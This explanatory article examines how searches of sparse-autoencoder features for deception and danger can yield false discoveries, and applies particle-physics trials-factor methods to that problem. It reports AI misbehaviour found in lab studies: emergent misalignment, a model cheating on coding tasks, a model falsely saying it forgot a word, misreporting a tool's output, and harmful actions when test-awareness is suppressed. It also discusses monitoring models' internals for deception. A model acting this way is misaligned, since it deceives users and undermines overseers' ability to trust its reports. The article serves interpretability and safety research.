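# False discoveries when searching millions of sparse-autoencoder features for deception and danger

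## What a feature dictionary is and how a search of it can go wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few parts drawn from a long learned list. Researchers call the list a dictionary and each entry a feature. Many features have a recognisable subject. In one dictionary, one feature is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another on discussions of neuroscience. Since 2024, AI companies have trained dictionaries with millions of features, and safety researchers search them for features that stand for deception, power-seeking or dangerous knowledge. They hope to tell when a model is lying from its internal activity, without relying on what it writes.

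A search of millions of features will return some matches by luck, and others that reflect a real pattern that has little to do with deception. Particle physicists and astronomers, who also look for rare signals in very large datasets, have established ways to correct for the size of a search and to measure how often it raises a false alarm. We don't know how many of the reported deception and danger features would hold up under the same methods.

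### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, often several thousand numbers long. These numbers are the model's activations, and the length of the list is the model's width. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things rather than standing for one concept.

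Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed an explanation. A network can store more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept gets its own direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap a little. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *n* dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, because one active concept looks like faint activity in others, but the interference stays low as long as few concepts are active at once. A toy network with two dimensions and five concepts represented only the two most important concepts when all five were active often. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real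 networks.

If real models do store concepts this way, recovering them means finding many more directions than the model has dimensions. An SAE attempts this in two steps. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form, which they applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. An encoder first turns the activations **x** into one number per feature:

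$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. That degree is the feature's activation on the token. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions **d**, each in proportion to its activation, plus a constant **c**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

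Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a great deal of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity and so trains the network to represent each token with few features. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Later designs enforce sparsity more directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep only the *k* most active features on each token and set the rest to zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give each feature a threshold below which it counts as off.

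The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and does not measure what those features mean. Researchers hope that the features that do this best match the concepts the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic of their two settings, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. The designs mostly found the directions that occurred most often. Recovery may be easier or harder in a real model, but the result is a reason to distinguish a dictionary's features from the model's own concepts. McDougall and colleagues call the dictionary's entries "latents" to keep the two separate.

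### Size, and what counts as a live feature

Early dictionaries were small. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues ran one of their main comparisons with only twice as many features as the model had dimensions. The dictionaries in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 7, 8 or 43 times as many features as dimensions, depending on the model. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4, and the largest of the three for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million. The argument for dictionaries this large is that a capable model knows a very large number of things, and a small dictionary would have to merge or omit most of them. Templeton and colleagues thought even 34 million features was probably orders of magnitude too few.

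A dictionary usually covers one layer. The Gemma Scope 2 release has SAEs for three places in every layer of five models, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also supplies features layer by layer. Anyone who searches a whole model therefore searches many dictionaries.

Some features stop activating altogether during training, and a search cannot find these "dead" features. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in their 1-million-feature dictionary were dead, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one, which leaves the largest with some 12 million live features. On average, fewer than 300 of these are active on a given token. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they did nothing to prevent it, but cut the share to 7% in their largest dictionary. That dictionary therefore has more live features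 than the 34-million one, although it has less than half as many features in total.

The number that matters for a search is the number of live features, which depends partly on the text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary never activated on a 10-million-token sample of web text. On a sample closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated.

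### Where labels come from

Nobody can read through 12 million features, so a language model writes a short description, or label, for each. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline gives the model 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and the model proposes what the snippets have in common. This costs about $200 per million features. Another model can then grade the label by using it to predict which other texts will activate the feature.

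A feature's label depends on which snippets are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the most strongly activating snippets tends to give clear labels that miss much of what the feature responds to, while using snippets from across all activation strengths can give labels too broad to mean anything. Grading does not always catch a bad label. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where a label covering every "stop" still scored well. They expect such failures to worsen as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adds that labels in ordinary language can be so vague and inconsistent that they have to be redone by hand.

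A label can also accurately describe the texts that activate a feature without showing which relevant texts fail to activate it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes features that look clear on their top examples but do not activate when the same content is worded differently, a failure concentrated in rare features. A researcher who searches for "deception" is searching these labels, which a language model wrote after seeing a few dozen fragments of text.

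### Luck, with twenty coins

Suppose someone tosses each of 20 coins ten times and reports only the luckiest, which came up heads nine times. Is that coin loaded?

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no real effect, in this case that the coin is fair. In a dictionary search, it is the assumption that a feature is unrelated to the concept sought. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For nine or more heads in ten tosses, it is 11 in 1,024, or 1.1%. *Statistics* (2026), a chapter of the particle physicists' standard handbook, warns against mistaking the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Physicists often convert a p-value to sigma, the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal distribution has a tail of that size. A p-value of 1.1% is 2.3 sigma. Particle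 physicists usually require five sigma to claim a discovery, which is a p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 3.5 million.

But nobody picked out that coin beforehand. The chance that at least one of 20 fair coins shows nine or more heads is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0107)^{20} \approx 0.19$$

which is less than one sigma. The 1.1% is the local p-value, for a coin named in advance, and the 19% is the global one, for the whole search. (Their ratio, about 18 here, is what physicists call the trials factor.) The 19% is also the family-wise error rate of the rule "call any coin with nine or more heads loaded", meaning the probability that the rule makes even one false accusation when all the coins are fair. This rate climbs quickly. Ten independent tests at the customary 5% level already carry a 40% risk of at least one false positive, as *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*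 works out.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict measure. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false, with the share counted as zero when nothing is reported. If all 20 coins are fair, every discovery is false and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. If four of the coins instead have heads on both sides, the rule always catches those four, and there is a 16% chance that it also flags at least one of the 16 fair coins. But the expected share of fair coins among those flagged is only about 3%.

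The right measure depends on how the results will be used. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend the FDR for screening, such as screening chemicals as potential drugs, because later tests will rule out a few false leads. Making a shortlist of candidate deception features is much like this kind of screening. Someone who wants to use a single feature as proof that a model is lying needs the stricter standard.

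### Matches that are not luck

A fair coin can also land heads a thousand times in a row because the person tossing it has learned to control the toss. The p-value is then tiny, and heads and tails were in fact not equally likely, but it would be wrong to conclude that the coin is loaded. Correcting for the other 19 coins doesn't prevent this mistake.

Dictionary searches are open to the same mistake. A search might compare 50 passages that contain lies, all from novels, with 50 honest passages from an encyclopedia. A feature that responds to fiction could be active on all of the lies and none of the honest passages. If its activity were unrelated to how the passages were labeled, the probability of such a perfect split would be about 1 in 10²⁹. Multiplying that by 12 million, to allow for every live feature in the largest Claude dictionary, gives roughly 1 in 10²², which is still far beyond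 five sigma. The match is not due to chance, but it occurs because the feature responds to fiction and all the lies came from novels.

Fiction is a confound here because it occurs alongside deception in the examples, so the feature may track fiction instead. Formal register could also be a confound if the lies came from corporate statements and the honest passages from chat. Secrecy as a topic is harder to separate from deception, because people who lie usually have something to hide. Templeton and colleagues labelled one Claude 3 Sonnet feature "secrecy or discreetness". It is active on talk of black ops, but also on a remark about giving to a synagogue under a pseudonym, which isn't deception in any sense that matters for safety.

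Physicists call chance variation in a sample statistical error, and a fault in the set-up that pushes every measurement the same way systematic error. The *Statistics* chapter treats them separately. Among the things that should affect belief in a new signal, it lists both confidence in the model behind the p-value and a correction for having looked in many places. Correcting for many tests addresses only statistical error, as does drawing a larger sample from the same source. The larger sample will expose a feature that scored well by chance, but it will make a confounded one look even more significant. To catch a confound, a researcher needs examples in which either the confound or deception is present without the other, such as honest dialogue in a novel or a lie in an encyclopedia entry.

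### Three claims about a deception feature

A feature that passes both tests may still support a weaker claim than its label suggests, because "deception feature" can mean three different things. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

The weakest claim about a deception feature is that it fires on text about deception. Labels rest on this kind of evidence, since they describe passages written by people, not by the model. The training text for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries did not include conversations in the model's chat format.

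Saying that the feature fires when the model itself deceives is a bigger claim. A model can process a spy novel without lying to anyone, and it might lie without activating any of the features that spy novels activate. Even a feature that fires during a conversation doesn't show that the model is deceiving. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for harmful AI might fire while a model explains that its developers trained it to be harmless. Testing the claim requires cases in which the model is known to deceive and similar cases in which it is honest.

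The most important claim for control is that the feature helps cause the deception. A feature could be active during every lie and contribute nothing to it. Testing for causation requires intervention, either steering, which adds the feature's direction to the model's activations, or ablation, which removes it. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on apostrophes. This mainly lowered the probability the model gave to "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's". However, a feature that affects the output can be hard to identify from the texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues report a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. A search that relies on what activates each feature could easily miss a deception feature of this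 kind.

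## What laboratories have reported, and how they searched

Anthropic and OpenAI have each searched dictionaries of features from their own commercial models and reported features connected with deception, manipulation or harm. Whether luck could explain these findings depends on how many features the researchers searched, how many examples they used to choose among them, and how many candidates they tried and dropped. Both companies publish some of these numbers.

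### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. Their three dictionaries all cover the model's middle layer, and the largest has about 12 million live features. The researchers searched the dictionaries in four ways.

The researchers' main method used targeted prompts. In the simplest version, a researcher writes one prompt about a concept, picks a token and lists the features most active on that token. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five features responded to the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. All five are reasonable matches, and the researchers relied on automatic labels to tell them apart quickly.

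Searching with a single prompt often turns up features for punctuation, grammar or particular words instead of the topic, so Templeton and colleagues moved on to sets of prompts, usually only a handful per set. They kept only the features that were active on every positive example, and they often added negative examples on which the feature had to be inactive. Claude wrote some of the prompts, including examples of AIs pretending to be good. To find one feature, which responds to unsafe code, they fitted a linear classifier to feature activations on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable programs.

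The researchers found this filtering very useful for excluding confounds, but a negative example excludes only the confounds it contains. In one experiment, they asked the model several questions about itself and discarded any feature that was also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features related to robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. Comparing with the weather question removed features for the question format, but not those that respond to AI as a subject. A question about another AI system would have been a closer control.

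The third method was to start from a feature already found and examine its nearest neighbours, the features whose directions are most similar to its own. Neighbours tend to have related subjects, and larger dictionaries divide a subject more finely. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A list of a dozen related danger features may therefore represent far fewer separate discoveries.

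The fourth method, attribution, selects features by their estimated effect on what the model writes next. Let Δ be the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens. The attribution of feature *i* is

$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\left(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \Delta\right)$$

This is the feature's activation multiplied by the rate at which Δ changes as the model's activity moves in the feature's direction. It estimates how much switching off the feature would lower Δ. It takes much less compute than ablation, which needs a separate run of the model for every feature.

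Templeton and colleagues tried attribution on a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer, the model has to get from Bryant to California and then to Sacramento. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest effect when ablated. Only three of the ten most active features had effects that large, and the California feature ranked 97th by activation. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. If deception works in a similar way, though, a list of the most active features could leave out most of the features that affect the answer.

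A dictionary may also have no feature for the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Searching for a concept without a feature still returns the closest matches, and their ranking does not show that the right feature is absent.

### The safety features and the evidence for them

An appendix to the study lists about 90 features that could matter for safety, with descriptions mostly written by Claude. Ten come under deception and social manipulation, and 14 under weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks.

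One of the best known is the "treacherous turns" feature. In AI safety, a treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that behaved well only because it was too weak to do otherwise starts to pursue its real aims. The passages that activate the feature most describe more ordinary events, such as a company changing its promises once a deal closes and an online platform bringing in advertisements after it has won its users. The appendix describes the feature as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event, which fits these passages better. A "biding time" feature responds to characters who wait years for revenge and to an army not yet strong enough to fight.

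The biological weapons feature also has two labels. The main text calls it "developing biological weapons" and the appendix "discussion of the threat of biological weapons". The first label suggests a dangerous skill, while any model trained on news articles might have a feature that fits the second. The published passages are general remarks about the threat, so the second label seems more accurate. The deception list includes two features that seem only loosely related to deception, one for expressions of empathy and another for text that takes a stance on a topic.

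For each safety feature, the study shows passages from the 20 inputs that activate it most, along with steering experiments. The researchers steered by clamping, or holding a feature's activation at a chosen value. They usually had to go beyond any value the feature reached on the dictionary's training text. When they held the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, the model wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. Extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, typically produced nonsense.

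These experiments are evidence that the features can influence behaviour in ways that match their labels. But the study describes no matching runs with random features, so we don't know how often steering an arbitrary feature this strongly would also produce something alarming. Templeton and colleagues did compare features with simpler directions, made by subtracting the model's activations on negative prompts from those on positive ones. In five of seven cases only the feature steered the model usefully, and in the other two both did. But they had picked those seven because steering with the feature already worked, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how often features fail.

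In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it falsely replied that it had. Among the features active just before the reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, whose top passages describe people in a quandary. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and said it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

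This is closer to what safety researchers want than a feature that responds to spy novels, because the model was saying something untrue. However, the researchers picked out the conflict feature after looking at a single prompt. It might be active whenever a request is awkward, even when the model answers truthfully.

Templeton and colleagues claimed much less than their feature labels might suggest. They thought it unsurprising that such features exist, since the training text contains many depictions of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. They also wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They were more interested in when the features activate, but left that question to later research.

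### OpenAI's persona features

A year later, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI started from bad behaviour they could already measure. Betley and colleagues had found that extra training on insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers reproduced it with datasets of about 6,000 examples each, containing insecure code or bad advice in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then looked for features that had become more active in the misaligned models.

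Their dictionary covers GPT-4o's middle layer and represents each token with 64 of its 2.1 million features. The search used 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. It narrowed down the features in three steps.

| Step | Features left | How Wang and colleagues chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.1 million | The whole dictionary |
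| Ranking | 1,000 | Largest average rise in activation on the 44 prompts, across nine misaligned models |
| First steering test | 40 | Most misaligned answers when added to the original GPT-4o at one fixed strength |
| Second steering test | 10 | Most misaligned answers at a strength set separately for each feature |

For the second steering test, the researchers tried 15 strengths per feature and used the highest that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. Of the final ten features, the most powerful had ranked tenth in the original ranking, and another had ranked 573rd. A large rise in activation was therefore not a reliable guide to a feature's effect on behaviour.

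The researchers interpreted the ten features only after choosing them. They named the strongest "toxic persona" because the passages that activate it most are mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Several others respond to sarcasm, and the rest include features for fan fiction, harsh reviews and first-person narrative. None of the ten has a label that mentions deception. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that further training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the misalignment spreads.

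The researchers selected features by their effects on behaviour, so nobody could favour one for its ominous label. But they used the same 44 prompts for the ranking, both steering tests and the main scores. The highest of many noisy scores usually overstate the true effects, so the ten features would probably look somewhat weaker on new prompts. We also do not know what a random feature would have done, because all 1,000 candidates had already become more active in the misaligned models.

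This objection applies less to some of the further checks. Subtracting the features' directions from the misaligned models made their answers less malicious. The rise in the toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison, although some of those models had been used to select the feature.

Wang and colleagues tested the toxic persona feature on data that had played no part in its selection. They collected 15,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and 15,000 ordinary prompts. They expected the feature to respond most to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a rule-breaking character. In a random pair of one such jailbreak and one ordinary prompt, the feature is more active on the jailbreak 96% of the time. When the pair is one such jailbreak and a jailbreak of another kind, it is more active on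 the role-playing one 93% of the time. This is good evidence, independent of the original 44 prompts, that the feature tracks transgressive characters.

The researchers also repeated the ranking without those prompts, using 100 examples from each of the datasets that had caused the misalignment. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and three of the sarcasm features were also in the top 100. Two of the ten, for conflict in fiction and first-person narrative, fell outside the top 1,000. An auditor with only the training data would have had a good chance of finding the main feature if they read far enough down the list.

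The feature might also work as an early warning. Its activation rose when as few as 5% of the training examples were bad, though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test score began to rise only when bad examples made up 25% of the health-advice data or 75% of the code data. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but behaved more deceptively elsewhere. But it was not very active in models that gave some malicious and often garbled answers after training on human-written text. Wang and colleagues think those answers have a different cause. If so, a monitor built on this one feature would miss some bad behaviour.

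They describe their case as relatively straightforward. The misbehaviour was already known, a model could easily grade it, and the extra training was brief and narrow, so the features responsible were likely to stand out. Someone looking for a form of deception that nobody has observed would have few of these advantages.

Later research partly supports the persona finding but also raises doubts about it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites several studies that found similar directions by other methods. It also cites Rao and colleagues, who argue that emergent misalignment and its repair are less robust than reported. The 2026 paper requires a matched random control for its own experiment.

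### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the first random control

Anthropic publishes a long report, called a system card, with each new model. Much of the alignment evidence in these cards comes from behaviour. In the summary for Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic compares the model with Claude Opus 4.8 on behavioural tests and finds the two roughly similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties. Some cards also cover the model's internal activity, and that work has included dictionary features since September 2025.

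That month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a search much like OpenAI's. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from the later stages of training. The account of the search omits the dictionary's size, but feature numbers go above one million. The researchers then compared an early snapshot with the finished model and ranked features by how much their average activation increased.

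They did this on several sets of test scenarios, some of which tempt the model to misbehave. A feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first on two of the sets, and one for machine-generated text ranked first on another. Features for fictional content and for discussions of AI safety also appeared in some of the top-ten lists. The same lists contained features for word fragments, programming syntax and the colons in data files. The researchers selected the four features for fakery, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety, and labelled them by hand.

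Anthropic interpreted the four as signs that the model had become more aware of being tested. Two control sets help support the choice. On ordinary documents like those used in early training, feature activations hardly changed. On generic chat questions they changed a lot, but the features that rose most represented the format of a chat. The rise in "fake content" therefore did not happen on every kind of text.

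To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time. Ten were dictionary features, including the original four, and the other four came from subtracting activations on paired prompts. In 100 tempting scenarios, the unaltered model never took the harmful action, and it usually remarked that the situation looked like a test. Suppressing any of the directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led the model to take harmful actions in up to 8 or 9 of the 100 scenarios.

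Anthropic then steered ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. These runs produced smaller drops in the remarks about testing and no harmful actions, which counts against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. But ten features is a small sample. If suppressing one feature in 20 were enough to cause harmful actions, a random sample of ten would contain no such feature about 60% of the time. The result also varied with the test, as harmful actions rose to a few percent on a set of 50 research-sabotage scenarios but stayed at zero on a set about financial crime.

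The researchers also tested the features without steering. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, which still misbehaved occasionally, and used the four features to predict which responses were harmful. The predictions were better than chance, but Anthropic stresses that they were quite weak.

The ranking turned up no features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic treats this as part of its evidence that the model was not engaged in sophisticated strategic deception, but warns that the experiments were "far from airtight". The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same ranking would reveal a deception feature in a model known to deceive. The ranking might also miss a deceptive tendency already present in the early snapshot, because the method measures only change.

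### Claude Opus 4.6 and a false answer about a tool

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes an automated pipeline that searches for features matching a list of concepts, including deception, distress and awareness of being tested. For each concept, the pipeline builds pairs of contrasting examples and uses them to identify the features. The researchers then monitored those features on a fraction of the transcripts from the model's later training. When the features indicated a possible problem, Claude filtered the transcripts for cases worth attention.

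The pipeline resembles the positive and negative prompts of 2024, but it runs automatically and then checks the model's own transcripts. The description doesn't include how many pairs the pipeline used per concept, how many transcripts the features flagged, or how many of those flags were harmless. Without the last two numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate a false-alarm rate.

An automated audit found that the model sometimes misreported what a tool returned. In one test, the researchers gave the model a tool that returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found that features related to bugs and deception were active, and the researchers investigated whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

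To find out why the model misreported the tool's answer, Anthropic built an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another on the way to an output. The graph showed two competing processes. One drew on the tool's answer, and the other, which was stronger, drew on a correct answer that the model had already worked out while reading the question. Anthropic concluded that the false report came from this earlier calculation and not from an intention to deceive.

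The features for deception and mistakes were nevertheless active after the model had given its answer. Anthropic interprets this as the model recognising the discrepancy and representing its own statement as misleading, perhaps even deceptive. To support this, Anthropic had the model continue the conversation in the user's place, and it wrote replies such as "are you sure?". But a user might say that about any number that looks wrong, so the evidence that the model registered a false statement is stronger than the evidence that it registered a deceptive one. Some of the features respond to false information and deliberate errors, so their activity alone doesn't show whether the model registered deception or only falsehood.

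The audit had already found the false statement without the features. The features prompted the researchers to ask whether the model meant to deceive, but relying on them to detect deceptive intent would have led to the wrong conclusion.

### What Anthropic now uses alongside features

The Opus 4.6 investigation also relied on an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe the content of activations in ordinary language. It writes 256 tokens to explain each activation. An oracle can mention things the dictionary has no feature for. But its long explanations also give readers more chances to find a word they expect, so researchers need to know how often that word would appear anyway.

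One experiment did include such a comparison. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in another language. The researchers applied the oracle to five of these conversations and counted mentions of the language the model was about to use. The oracle mentioned that language more often than others well before the switch. In one of the conversations, a dictionary feature for Russia became active early in the user's message, which was consistent with the oracle's output. For the false tool result, the card quotes oracle explanations that mention deception, but its discussion of the case includes no comparable count from honest answers.

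Anthropic also changed how it suppresses the model's awareness of being tested. Ten of the 14 directions it used for Sonnet 4.5 were dictionary features, but for Opus 4.6 it used four directions, all obtained by subtracting activations on paired prompts. The controls were activation differences between neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing one of the four directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, while suppressing the other three or the controls had substantially smaller effects. These controls don't test the deception features in the monitoring pipeline, which Anthropic selected and used differently.

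Anthropic still used dictionary features to study Claude Mythos Preview, which it introduced as its most capable model to date. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, describes a dictionary trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, as for Opus 4.6. Researchers used gradients to identify the important features, on the same principle as the 2024 attribution method. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

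Choosing features this way has an advantage over choosing the most active ones, because it favours features that influence what the model does. But it doesn't test whether the labels are accurate. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" could contribute heavily to a suspicious action and still have little to do with manipulation, if that label was only the best short description of the passages that activate it most.

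## How many features match by chance: trials factors from particle physics

The size of a dictionary is enough for a first estimate of how many of its features would match a concept by chance. Particle physicists have made estimates of this kind since the 1960s. They call the problem the look-elsewhere effect, because an excess in one place is less surprising if an excess somewhere else would have interested them just as much. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) reviews methods for dealing with it, only some of which apply to dictionaries.

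### From one test to 12 million

Suppose a search tests *N* null features, meaning features that have nothing to do with the concept, and each has probability *p* of passing the threshold by luck. If the tests are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$p_{\text{global}} = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

The 20-coin example uses this calculation. When *Np* is much smaller than 1, the result is very close to *Np*, so the trials factor is roughly the number of tests.

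Solving the formula for *p* gives the Šidák threshold, *p* = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*), which each feature must reach to keep the family-wise error rate at α. The simpler Bonferroni threshold, *p* = α/*N*, relies on the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This holds however the tests are correlated, while the Šidák threshold is exact only for independent tests. For 12 million live features and an error rate of 5%, the Šidák threshold is 4.27 × 10⁻⁹ and the Bonferroni threshold is 4.17 × 10⁻⁹, both about 5.8 sigma.

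| Threshold for each feature | p-value | Null features expected to pass, out of 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 16,000 |
| 4 sigma | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 380 |
| 5 sigma | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 |
| 5.8 sigma | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.05 |
| 7.5 sigma | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0000003 |

A three-sigma result would be respectable in a study of one feature chosen in advance, but in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, about 16,000 features would reach that level by chance. Even at five sigma, the probability that at least one feature passes by chance is about 97%. A single feature would need to reach about 7.5 sigma for the result to be significant at five sigma across the whole search.

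The threshold rises slowly as the search grows. Searching OpenAI's dictionary of 2.1 million features requires about 5.5 sigma for a 5% error rate, and searching 12 million features for 100 different concepts requires about 6.5. Miscounting the live features by a factor of two therefore barely changes the threshold, but leaving out the correction lowers it a great deal.

These calculations assume that a p-value of a few in a billion is accurate. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) reports that statisticians are very sceptical of probabilities so far out in the tail of a distribution. Physicists can partly answer this concern because they count events, and there are good reasons to expect such counts to follow a known distribution. Feature activations are zero on most tokens and occasionally large, so they are far from normally distributed. A researcher who divides a difference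 in average activation by its standard error and looks up the result in a normal table could get far more five-sigma features by chance than the 3.4 expected.

### Where five sigma comes from

The five-sigma rule began as a rough allowance for the number of places physicists were looking. In the 1960s they searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms, and many of the bumps they reported later disappeared. In a 1968 survey, Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance would produce more than a hundred three-sigma bumps and about three four-sigma bumps a year, but only one five-sigma bump every 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma. Physicists would have needed 120 years at the same rate to examine as many potential bumps as the largest Claude dictionary has live features.

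Experienced physicists can also mistake chance fluctuations for signals. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a program that mixed an experimenter's real histogram with a hundred others simulated from a smooth curve. The first person to use it picked two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) says that many physicists now apply the rule without knowing why it was introduced. Lyons gives two further reasons for a high threshold. First, systematic errors are hard to estimate. If the dominant systematic error is twice what physicists estimated, a five-sigma result is really a 2.5-sigma one, and its p-value is about 20,000 times larger. Second, an implausible claim needs more evidence than an expected one.

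Lyons thinks a single threshold is too blunt and, mainly to provoke discussion, suggests a graded scale: three sigma for a process that established theory already predicts, seven for supersymmetric particles or gravitational waves, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. Deception features could have a graded scale too. Features for text about lying are expected, so accepting one doesn't take much evidence. A feature that is active only when the model itself lies would be more surprising, so it would need more evidence.

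Grosso and colleagues propose applying the five-sigma rule to the global significance, so that each analysis explicitly corrects for the size of its own search. For broad searches that only look for anomalies, they recommend flagging anything above three sigma globally and testing it on fresh data before claiming a discovery. In a 12-million-feature dictionary, three sigma globally corresponds to about 6.3 sigma for a single feature.

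### Scanning a continuous range

Physicists often don't need the full Bonferroni correction, because neighbouring tests overlap. When they search for a particle of unknown mass, they test many possible masses, and an excess at one also raises the score at nearby masses. Thousands of tests may then amount to only a few dozen independent ones.

The direct way to allow for searching in many places is to simulate data with no particle in it, repeat the whole scan on each simulation, and count how often the best score beats the best score in the real data. At five sigma this takes around 10 million simulations. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) gives a shortcut that needs about a hundred.

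Let *q* be the score at a given mass, scaled so that its square root is the local significance in sigma. As the mass increases, *q* rises and falls, and an upcrossing of level *c* is a point where it climbs through *c*. If *q* is above *c* anywhere, it either started above *c* or climbed through it, so the global p-value is at most the local one plus the expected number of upcrossings.

Upcrossings of a high level are too rare to count in a few simulations. But the statistician Robert Davies had already worked out how quickly their number falls as the level rises. Gross and Vitells therefore count upcrossings at a low level *c*₀, where there are plenty, and extrapolate. For a search with one unknown signal strength, the result is

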